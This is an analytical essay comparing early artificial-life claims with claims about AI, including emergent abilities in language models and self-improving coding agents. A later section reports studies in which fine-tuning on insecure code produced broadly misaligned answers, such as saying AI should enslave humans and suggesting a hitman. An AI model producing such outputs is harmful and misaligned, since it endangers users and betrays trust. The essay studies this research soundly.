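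| Claim | Main outcome | What happened | How quietly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs can be alive | Redefined, then rarely repeated | Langton proposed studying "animate" objects; the thesis itself is still open | Partly |
| New organisms between 2040 and 2090 | Still open | Farmer made a similar forecast in 1996 | Not withdrawn |
| Open-ended evolution in Tierra | Postponed, then given up | Ray moved his hopes to the network version, and in 2000 wrote that Tierra always stops evolving | In print, but without mentioning the first claim |
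| Computation peaks at the edge of chaos | Publicly refuted in its testable form, then redefined | Mitchell and colleagues could not reproduce Packard's result; Langton changed the measure | Openly |
| A statistical test for open-ended evolution | Redefined | Geb passed, and later workshops split the goal into several kinds | Openly |
| Evolution in Avida | Narrowed | The claim of unlimited complexity faded; the narrower result on EQU held | The broad claim, quietly |

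Of the six claims, only Adami and Brown's remark about unlimited complexity can fairly be called "quietly dropped", since they don't seem to have defended it or taken it back. The description is half right for the idea that programs can be alive, because Langton discussed the problem in print but most people just stopped making the claim. For Tierra, it applies only to Ray's failure to say that he was contradicting himself. The claims about the edge of chaos and the statistical test changed through open argument between named researchers, and the forecast's deadline is still decades away.

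These cases probably make the field look more open than it was, because they are all claims that other researchers argued about in print. A claim that nobody answered would be much more likely to be dropped without comment, and would not be on the list. Bak's prediction that economics and psychology would become hard sciences may be an example. They did not do so in the way he described, and few people remember the prediction.

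The impression that artificial life researchers dropped their claims may come partly from their later careers. Langton stopped publishing, Ray turned to other subjects, and Farmer and Packard started a company. Brown and Michael suggest that entrepreneurs move on to new ventures when expectations fall. But Farmer left in 1991, when interest in artificial life was still rising, so falling expectations don't explain his departure.

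Some of the claims also persisted despite the arguments against them because their terms came into common use. Li Vigni argues that the Santa Fe Institute failed to establish complexity as a new discipline, although phrases such as "edge of chaos", "tipping point" and "emergence" spread widely. People can pick up a phrase without learning the evidence for or against the claim behind it, which would help explain why machine learning researchers can still cite a study of the edge of chaos for the opposite of what it found.

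### The field's own account

Artificial life researchers usually say that they made rough claims when the field was young and later replaced them with better ones, as happens in any science. About ten years after the first workshop, Langton wrote that his original manifesto had "stood up rather well" and that researchers had learned a lot as the field "matured".

This fits the work on measurement well. Each new version of the activity test addressed a specific fault in the previous one, and the EQU experiment was much better designed than anything in the first papers on Tierra. Mitchell also publicly gave up the larger ambition of a unified theory of complex systems, telling Horgan, "I don't even know what that would mean."

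It fits the question of life less well. Right after praising the manifesto, Langton admitted a fundamental problem with the claim that machines could really be alive, and thirty years later there is still no agreed way to settle it. Helmreich gives a different reason why the idea lost its appeal. Artificial life researchers treated genes as a code that could run on any material. Biologists have since found that microbes in the sea constantly pass genes to unrelated neighbours, which makes even the boundaries of a species uncertain. He concludes that the old view of life as pure form "can no longer be sustained". But gene swapping only makes that view less attractive. It doesn't refute it, because it shows only that real heredity is messier than the models, and a programmer could add gene swapping to a simulation.

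Some researchers have settled on a position between the strong and weak theses. Lindegaard, an anthropologist who spent about seven months with the Ikegami Lab, an artificial life group in Japan, reports that its members think the best way to understand "life" is to construct it, in software, chemical dishes or robots. They can work this way for years without deciding whether anything they build is alive. This seems mature, but it also makes the original question easy to avoid.

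### The hype cycle

The consultancy Gartner popularized a different account of rising and falling promises. In its "hype cycle", expectations of a new technology shoot up, collapse, and then recover to a realistic level as people learn what it is good for. If every technology followed this cycle, AI would go through a stage of disappointment too, as artificial life did.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, cites a 2016 paper by Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert for the criticism that this model is inaccurate and simplistic. In his summary, the model leaves out the complicated and often accidental factors that drive innovation, and it can mislead people who base decisions on it.

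Brown and Michael had pointed out a deeper problem, which is that the reasoning is circular. People judge a technology to be at an early stage because expectations are high, then use the early stage to explain the high expectations. The curve explains nothing unless there is some other way to tell how far the technology has developed.

Artificial life doesn't follow the curve closely either. Use of the phrase in books levelled off after its peak, without an obvious collapse. The six claims also took separate paths, so averaging them into one curve would hide most of what happened. The edge of chaos claim was in doubt by 1993, eight years before Geb passed the statistical test and ten years before the EQU result.

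### Deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that some promises don't rise and fall in this way because they have no deadline. He calls this "deep hype". People find out fairly soon whether ordinary hype about a product or a breakthrough was justified. Deep hype is about transforming civilisation at some vague future time, so nobody can check it now and the excitement can last for decades.

Belsunces Gonçalves uses the example of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. He lists four uncertainties about the technology itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. Another five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. He argues that venture capitalists benefit from this uncertainty because it lets them keep raising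 money for something that doesn't yet exist. A vague promise also lasts longer, because its supporters can change what it means after a disappointment.

The 1990 forecast of new organisms fits parts of this description well. Farmer and Belin promised an enormous change, allowed up to a century for it, and used loose criteria for life. But they gave dates and admitted that they might be wrong. They also had no investors, so people evidently make vague promises of enormous change even without venture capital.

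The concept of deep hype has serious weaknesses. Belsunces Gonçalves says its promises are almost impossible to verify, but several of the forecasts he quotes have dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, said it would begin to happen in 2030. People may argue about whether a particular system counts as AGI, but these forecasts are much easier to check than one for 2090. Some of the promised benefits are even easier to check. OpenAI said AGI could help discover new scientific knowledge, and AI systems that are not generally considered AGI are already doing that.

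It is also hard to see what would count against the theory. Belsunces Gonçalves treats short timelines as hype because they create urgency, and long ones as hype because they postpone the test. He thinks optimists who promise abundance and people who warn of catastrophe both feed the hype. He names Eliezer Yudkowsky among AGI's prominent proponents, but also cites Yudkowsky's article calling for AI development to be shut down. The concept doesn't distinguish much if it covers both the people raising money for a technology and someone trying to stop it.

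The paper also contains careless errors. It dates an open letter of March 2023 to six days after a Senate hearing in May of that year, and uses this order to describe how the two set off a wave of media coverage. Its opening definition of AGI still has the placeholder "REF" where a citation should be. These errors don't refute the argument, but the evidence consists of statements that Belsunces Gonçalves selected, so it matters how carefully he handled them.

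Even a better version of the theory would not settle whether a forecast is true, because investors and the scientists who make it can profit either way. If Legg had a financial interest in AGI, that would be a reason to examine his forecast more closely, but it would be little evidence of what will exist in 2028.

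## Abilities said to emerge in larger language models

The best-known claim of emergence in AI was about language models that people had already built and tested, unlike the systems in Legg's forecast for 2028. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its size is the number of its parameters, the values that training adjusts. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and by 2022 researchers knew that loss falls smoothly and predictably as models grow and train on more text. Wei and colleagues collected tasks that didn't seem to follow this pattern. On each of them, models did no better than guessing across a wide range of sizes, and then a larger one did much better.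 Some of their examples:

| Ability | Model in which it appeared | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering questions truthfully where people often go wrong | Gopher | 280 billion |
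| Telling which sense of a word a sentence uses | PaLM | 540 billion |
| Solving maths problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion |

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

These sizes are now out of date, and Wei and colleagues never treated them as fixed. They wrote that a smaller model might gain the same ability from better training data. This had already happened with instruction following, which seemed to need 68 billion parameters until other researchers produced it in smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues were also more careful than Ray had been about Tierra. They asked whether even larger models would gain more new abilities, but didn't promise that they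 would.

They claimed that the abilities appeared suddenly and unpredictably. Both properties are easy to confuse with whether an ability is real. A model might really be able to add even if it had improved gradually and predictably. A sudden improvement could also be easy to forecast, like water boiling at 100°C.

In the paper's best example of unpredictability, GPT-3's developers found that even their largest model did no better than chance at telling word senses apart. They suspected its architecture or training, and suggested a different design. PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and about three times as many parameters, so GPT-3's developers had misjudged what their model lacked.

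### The metric objection

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose a correct answer is L tokens long, and a model has a probability p of getting each token right. If the errors are independent, the probability of a completely correct answer is

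accuracy = p^L

For an answer of 30 tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 6 to 0.3, but if only perfect answers get credit, the model seems to go from being unable to do the task to usually succeeding. A short test exaggerates this change. With 200 questions, the weakest model would most likely score zero, although its true success rate is slightly higher. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged isn't true, but the curve still looks much like the published ones.

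Wei and colleagues had noted that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual improvement, and on six tasks they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even while models scored close to chance. But they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice questions, which don't have long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, because a model gets full credit if it gives the right option the highest probability and none otherwise. If that probability rises from 24% to 28% and overtakes the other options, the score goes from 0 to 1.

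"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested its explanation, that sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, on GPT-3 models multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When answers were scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. With all-or-nothing scoring but many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. This is good evidence that the small models already had some ability. It is weaker evidence that progress was smooth, because only four sizes were available, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next.

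"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that was the source of many claims of emergence. Possible jumps appeared under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, multiple-choice grading and exact matching. That share would be stronger evidence that the metric creates the jumps if the paper had compared it with how often each metric is used. Two very popular metrics would account for most of the claims even if the choice of metric made no difference. In a more convincing, direct test, tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped under multiple-choice grading were rescored with a metric based on the probabilities the models assigned to the answers, and the jumps disappeared.

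Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. In networks that compressed and rebuilt small photographs, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild them seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar results with handwritten characters and digits by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that every published jump arose this way.

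The paper says it should not be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less careful when he told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

None of this casts doubt on the abilities themselves. A model that gets 74% of its answers completely right does so under any metric, and if the objection is correct, the smaller models already had some of the ability. All-or-nothing scoring may also be the right choice for some tasks, such as entering the account number for a bank transfer, where one wrong digit makes the whole transfer fail.

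Langton's critics had complained that supporters of the edge of chaos kept changing the measure to save the claim. In the debate over language models, critics changed the measure to argue against a claim of emergence. Either change can be legitimate, but someone has to show that the new measure tracks what people care about.

### Was the change sudden?

Later researchers looked for jumps that would remain under a better metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by training loss instead of size. Size had become a poor guide to performance. LLaMA-13B, trained on more and better-filtered text, beat a GPT-3 model more than 13 times as large on the MMLU benchmark. The team trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss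 performed about equally well, regardless of size.

On eight of the tests, performance improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of maths word problems in each language), it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. This pattern remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability that models assigned to the correct option on the two exams.

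Du and colleagues also tried the Brier score, the metric that had removed LaMDA's jumps. It adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. On a question with four options, someone who knows nothing and gives each 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The models' scores improved before the loss fell to 2.2, but stayed at 0.75 or above until then. The models had become less confident in wrong answers without learning the correct ones. The same might be true of some of LaMDA's smooth improvement.

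Du and colleagues concluded that continuous metrics cannot remove the tipping point. That seems right for these two exams, but performance rose gradually after it rather than jumping. The loss figure of 2.2 also does not apply generally, because loss depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens.

Whether a model acquires an ability also depends partly on chance. Every training run starts from random parameters, and researchers usually train only one large model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times from different random starts to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models generalising well and others hardly at all. The two groups were still visible under a continuous measure of error.

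Training only one model of each size can make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose the share of training runs that learn to add rises steadily over four sizes, from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80%. Someone who trains one model of each size could easily see two failures followed by two successes, and report that the ability emerges at the third size. Zhao and colleagues found that, on the same task and with the same data, some random starts produced a sudden curve and others a smooth one.

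Their result counts partly against both sides. Each model either had the skill or didn't, so the metric did not create the difference. But the size at which the skill seemed to appear depended partly on luck, and some much smaller models could have learned it. There was also a real minimum, since no model with fewer than three layers managed the longer sums.

They found the same two groups in a more realistic setting. They scrambled part of an existing language model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of data that included MMLU questions. One group scored close to 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because those models did not answer in the required format. Part of what emerges on such a test may therefore be the ability to take a multiple-choice exam rather than the knowledge the exam is supposed to measure.

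Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when abilities appear during training, using models with 14 to 410 million parameters trained from ten random starts at each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability a model gave the right number stayed very low for thousands of training steps, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The timing of this jump varied from run to run, but it came earlier on average in larger models. Some small models never learned the task, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did.

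The jump coincided with a change in attention, the part of the network that sets how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. To test whether this change caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from just after the jump and put them into a copy of the network saved just before it. This restored most of the missing performance. In a simpler task where they knew the correct pattern, nudging the network's attention towards it made learning smooth and almost immediate.

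This is the best evidence here that some changes really are sudden, because it combines a continuous metric with a cause inside the network. But the models were tiny, the tasks were simple, and an ability that appears suddenly during training may not appear suddenly as models get larger. Conversely, *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) points out that a network may acquire several abilities at once, so that their average improves smoothly even if each arrives abruptly.

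The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, and that nobody yet knows which jumps reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms. Another review, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), recommends that anyone who reports emergence first try a continuous score, vary the prompts, account for the difficulty of the questions, and look for signs that progress inside the network preceded the visible jump.

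### Could anyone have forecast it?

Wei and colleagues said that nobody could predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. On a narrow reading this is true, because when smaller models all score at the level of guessing, their scores don't show when larger models will start to do better, though other methods of prediction might still work.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found one. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on examples of a particular task. It brings out an ability in models that are too weak to show it otherwise, and the more examples there are, the weaker the model can be. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data and noted the loss at which the ability appeared each time. They fitted the results with the formula

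E = k × (log D)^α + C

where E is that loss, D is the number of examples, and k, α and C are constants they estimated. They then extended the curve back to the handful of examples that a person might put in a prompt. This gives a forecast of how good a model has to be before it can do the task without fine-tuning.

They made the forecasts from models with 3 billion parameters and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. All four forecasts came close to the true value. How far ahead the method could forecast depended on the task. For MMLU, the first model to show the ability took 4.3 times as much computing power to train as the best model needed for the forecast. The figure was 3.9 for maths word problems, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

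This refutes the idea that such abilities are unpredictable in principle, but it is a modest success. Snell and colleagues noted that OpenAI had made forecasts 1,000 times ahead for abilities that had already begun to improve. They also tested their method on abilities that they knew had appeared. Their one real forecast was that models in Meta's LLaMA 2 series would begin to solve a set of hard programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, which they could not check because the largest model in the series had 70 billion.

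Continuous metrics also help with forecasting. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, a set of experiments on how to choose between training datasets. In these experiments, continuous metrics from models trained with 0.01% of the final computing power made results on several well-known tests, including MMLU, more than 80% predictable.

A smooth metric can help predict an ability only if researchers know in advance what to measure. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that finding a smooth metric after an ability has appeared may be hindsight bias. People often care about the all-or-nothing result, and it isn't clear that a smooth metric would have let them predict it. This is a serious objection to treating the metric paper as reassurance about future models. Snell and colleagues' method has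 the same weakness, because nobody can fine-tune a model on a task they haven't thought of.

### A demand for a simpler description

Krakauer and colleagues had a different complaint, which was that sudden improvement has little to do with emergence in the first place. All three are affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute, and one of them, Melanie Mitchell, had led the 1993 repetition of Packard's experiment. They separated three kinds of claim that people make about language models:

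1. Performance on some task jumps as the model or its training data grows.
2. A model can do something that nobody specifically trained it to do.
3. A model that has only learned to predict tokens has built an internal model of the world the tokens describe.

Krakauer and colleagues found the evidence provocative but incomplete in all three cases. They thought it lacked a simpler description of what goes on inside the network. An engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and total mass, without following a single molecule. The flow is emergent because this shorter description works without the molecular details. Krakauer and colleagues wanted a similar description of language models, in which a small number of internal variables predict what the model will do without reference to its billions of parameters.

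A sudden jump in ability is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A half-written computer program may do nothing until the programmer adds the last loop, and then suddenly work, but nobody would call that emergence. Krakauer and colleagues thought that training might program a language model in much the same way. They distinguished between systems such as crystals, whose simple parts produce complicated structure, and systems such as brains and language models, which absorb structure from complicated surroundings. A language model's impressive behaviour may only show how much was in its training text.

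Krakauer and colleagues count a pattern as emergent only if there is a shortcut to predicting it, whereas Bedau counts it as weakly emergent only if there is none. The lone glider in the Game of Life is so easy to predict that it fails Bedau's test and seems to pass theirs. So two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether anything has emerged.

Krakauer and colleagues' best example of an internal world model was OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had nonetheless formed a representation of the board. But another study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues saw only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves.

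They also questioned whether the abilities are real, which the metric objection does not do. A model may have memorised similar questions from its training text, or found a shortcut that works only on the test. They cited abilities that others had called emergent but that later proved fragile. Settling the question requires testing the model on new kinds of problems, whichever metric is used.

Requiring a simpler description is a good standard for explaining an ability but much less useful for deciding whether to worry about one, since a model that can break into a computer network is equally dangerous whether or not anyone can describe its workings briefly. Krakauer and colleagues also argued that language models had shown emergent capabilities at best, and not emergent intelligence, which they defined as doing more with less. Their judgement depends heavily on that definition, and it concerned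 the models of 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) use the word in yet another way in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the reply contains a security flaw without mentioning it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming, such as by writing that AI should enslave humans and suggesting a hitman to someone who was tired of her husband.

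On selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, meaning they clashed badly with human values. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. When the newer GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned in the same way, about 50% of its answers were misaligned. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

The control experiments are the strongest part of the work. Models didn't show the effect when fine-tuned on secure code, or on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. The insecure code was identical, so something about the apparent intention behind it must have mattered. Fine-tuning on sequences of numbers alone had a similar effect, mostly when the test questions were formatted like the training examples. The sequences came from a model instructed to be evil and often included numbers such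 as 666.

Krakauer and colleagues would class this effect as something nobody trained the model to do. But in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley and colleagues use Wei's definition to defend calling it "emergent". They report that the effect is stronger in larger models, with almost none in GPT-4o-mini and very little in GPT-3.5. They reply to Krakauer and colleagues that this meaning of "emergent" is already well established in research on language models. This is a fair defence of the word, but it does not provide the requested internal description.

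The effect itself is probably real, since other researchers have found it with other models and data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), for example, fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to about 41%.

The size of the effect is much less certain, because it depends on a threshold. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values, and counted anything below 30 as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work showing that the rate changes substantially when other judges or thresholds are used on the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. This objection is similar to the metric objection. It makes the 20% figure doubtful, but it doesn't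 explain why the control models did so much better under the same judge and threshold.

The cause may also be broader than bad intentions. *Position* (2026), which argues that this kind of research needs stronger evidence, reports fine-tuning on two sets of harmless but unusual preferences, one about aesthetics and the other scatological. Of the coherent answers, 54 out of 918 (about 6%) and 47 out of 1,039 (about 5%) counted as misaligned. These rates are close to some that other researchers have reported for smaller models fine-tuned on insecure code, but far below those for GPT-4o.

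There is little evidence that misalignment appears suddenly. When Betley and colleagues tracked an open model through fine-tuning, its probability of giving misaligned answers diverged from the control's after about 40 steps and then rose steadily. They also showed that the effect is stronger in larger models, but conceded that it is hard to prove weak models incapable of it.

They knew of nobody who had predicted anything like it. People can do better now that they know what to look for. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. But this predicts where a known effect will be strongest, which is much easier than foreseeing the effect itself.

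*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers a candidate for the simpler description. It traces the effect to a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that are present before any fine-tuning and seem to correspond to a persona, or type of character. Removing these directions during fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%, with larger additions producing higher rates.

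The intervention works in both directions, which makes it better evidence than Krakauer and colleagues had for OthelloGPT. A few internal variables appear to control a broad pattern of behaviour, much as pressure controls the flow of water in a pipe. The description is still partial, since it doesn't let researchers predict which training data will bring out the persona. They also still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects.

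## Self-replicating programs and societies of AI agents

Some recent claims are closer to those of the 1990s because they concern populations of programs that copy, rewrite or communicate with one another. Tierra and Avida each started with a hand-written program that could already copy itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked whether such a program could arise from random code.

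### Replicators from random code

Their main experiment is a soup of 131,072 strings, each made of 64 random bytes. A byte can have 256 values, and ten of these are instructions in a tiny programming language called BFF. The instructions move two pointers, increase or decrease a byte by one, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and repeat a stretch of code. Nearly all the other values do nothing.

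In each round, or epoch, the software pairs strings at random, joins each pair into a 128-byte string, and runs it as a program. Since the program and its data are the same string, running it can change either half. The software then cuts the string in two and returns the halves to the soup. It also mutates a few bytes at random. A string that overwrites its partners with copies of itself can soon fill the soup, even though no rule scores the strings.

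It is hard to check whether a given string can copy itself, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues looked for takeovers instead. They used a measure that they called high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = entropy of the single bytes − compressed length per byte

Both quantities are in bits. In random noise each byte has an entropy of 8 bits and compression saves nothing, so the result is 8 − 8 = 0. Suppose instead that the soup contains only copies of one string whose 64 bytes are all different. Each byte still has an entropy of 6 bits, but the whole soup compresses to almost nothing, so the result is close to 6. The researchers also gave every byte a tag that moved with it when a program copied it. In one run, they used the tags to trace the first replicator back to the string where it had appeared, at epoch 2,355.

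They ran each of these set-ups 1,000 times:

| Set-up | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, with mutation | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random start, no mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Random start, with mutation | 128 | 0.3% |
| The same, plus one hand-written replicator | 128 | 22% |

These controls are better than any in the first papers on Tierra. The last row shows that 128 epochs is often long enough for a replicator to take over, so the row above it suggests that few soups contained one at the start. The second row shows that mutation isn't necessary for replicators to arise. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators came mostly from strings modifying themselves and each other.

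They also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, and a variant of it, but neither kind of soup produced a replicator on its own, even after billions of executions. The shortest replicator they could write took 60 bytes in SUBLEQ and 25 in the variant, and either would spread if they put it in the soup. So whether replicators arise on their own seems to depend on the language allowing very short programs to copy themselves.

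### A correction after two years

A Google team that included Agüera y Arcas has since revised the main conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had a direct test for replicators, which runs a string with random partners for five generations and checks how much of it survives. This let them separate a replicator's first appearance from its takeover. They counted how many strings they had to test, on average, before finding one:

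| Source of the strings | Strings tested |
|---|---|
| The soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 made more common | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the two pointers to matching positions in the two strings. Knierim and colleagues concluded that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful way to search for replicators.

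The comparison favors the last two methods a little, because they use a programmer's knowledge of which bytes are useful. Without that knowledge, random sampling was about six times slower than the soup, and mutating strings at roughly the soup's rate of change, with all byte values equally likely, was nearly 90 times slower. The soup therefore did better than uninformed random search, but not as well as simple methods that used that knowledge. Takeovers still required interaction, because a string can take over only by writing on other strings.

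In their first sentence, Knierim and colleagues named the claim they were correcting, which Ray did not do when he gave up his claim about Tierra.

There is much less evidence about what happens after a takeover. *Computational Life* says in its abstract that "increasingly complex dynamics continue to emerge", but in its discussion it calls the evidence for this anecdotal. In the run with the traced replicator, zeros spread through the soup, and then a new family of replicators took over. In another experiment, the strings were code for the Z80, a real processor, and could interact only with their neighbours on a grid. The first replicators copied themselves in a roundabout way and settled into a few coexisting types. Replicators that used the processor's built-in instruction for copying blocks of memory later replaced them.

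Ray saw the same kind of early rivalry in Tierra before it plateaued. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues chose the examples themselves and did not measure how long new kinds of replicator kept appearing. They also used takeover by replicators as their sign that life had begun, an easier standard than Ray's in 1991, which also required open-ended evolution.

### Open-endedness for an observer

AI researchers have also taken up open-endedness as a goal. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argued that any AI better than people at a wide range of tasks would have to keep making discoveries. They called a system open-ended if an observer finds its output both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting item T after studying the first t items. Then:

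- The output is novel if, for any t and any later T, there is an item T′ still further ahead with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- The output is learnable if studying more always helps, so that ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

Suppose a magazine prints a series of knitting patterns, each using every stitch from the earlier patterns plus one new stitch. A reader's error on a pattern is the number of its stitches that the reader hasn't seen before.

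| Patterns studied | Error on pattern 4 | Error on pattern 5 | Error on pattern 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Errors rise along each row, so the series is novel, and fall down each column, so it is learnable. It would not be novel to an expert who knows every stitch, or learnable to someone who can't follow a pattern. Television static is not novel either, because once a viewer has learned that the picture is random, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. The same reasoning rules out Hintze's system, whose endless new entities are all statistically alike.

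The definition is more precise than the 2019 overview's reference to "interesting" new kinds of entities, but observers still judge what is interesting when they decide which errors to count.

Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness also allows for a time limit. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on billions of possible tasks in a simulated 3D world. After about a month of training, it began to develop fewer new abilities, so they call it open-ended with a horizon of about one month. By the same reasoning, Tierra was probably open-ended for a while, and Ray would only have needed to add a time limit to his claim. Stating a horizon makes such claims more honest, but it also makes it much easier for a system to qualify as open-ended.

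Hughes and colleagues argued that a language model trained on a fixed dataset can't be open-ended, because an observer who had modelled the data would eventually find nothing new in the model's output. They accepted that a model might still look open-ended to people, since no person could model that much text. They proposed putting language models inside an evolutionary search, where the models would vary the candidates and judge which were interesting.

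Unlike the older systems, a language model can change ordinary code in ways that often work, because it has learned from a vast amount of human-written code. Ray had to invent a machine language for Tierra in which programs could survive random changes. A language model can also compare new candidates with what people already know, whereas Ray had to go through Tierra's creatures himself.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

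Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a search of this kind in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It starts with one coding agent, a short program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent reads records of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes an improvement, and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

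On SWE-bench, a test of problems from real software projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only to 30.7% on the full test. Some of that gap is probably due to luck, since the agent that does best on 50 tasks was likely lucky on them.

In one control, the original agent wrote all the changes, so improved agents never got to improve others, and progress soon tapered off. In another, the system kept only the latest version instead of an archive, and one bad change made later progress harder. The improvements also carried over to a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks with the original agent and 59.5% with the evolved one. This is good evidence that the agents improved themselves and that the changes were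 not specific to one model.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is weak evidence for the "open-ended evolution" in its paper's subtitle. The SWE-bench run produced 80 new agents in about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues called it an open question whether a longer run would keep improving. The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. A rising test score can't show endless novelty, because it can't go above 100%. To apply Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, researchers would have to ask programmers to predict each new agent's features, then check whether the predictions improved with practice while later agents still surprised them.

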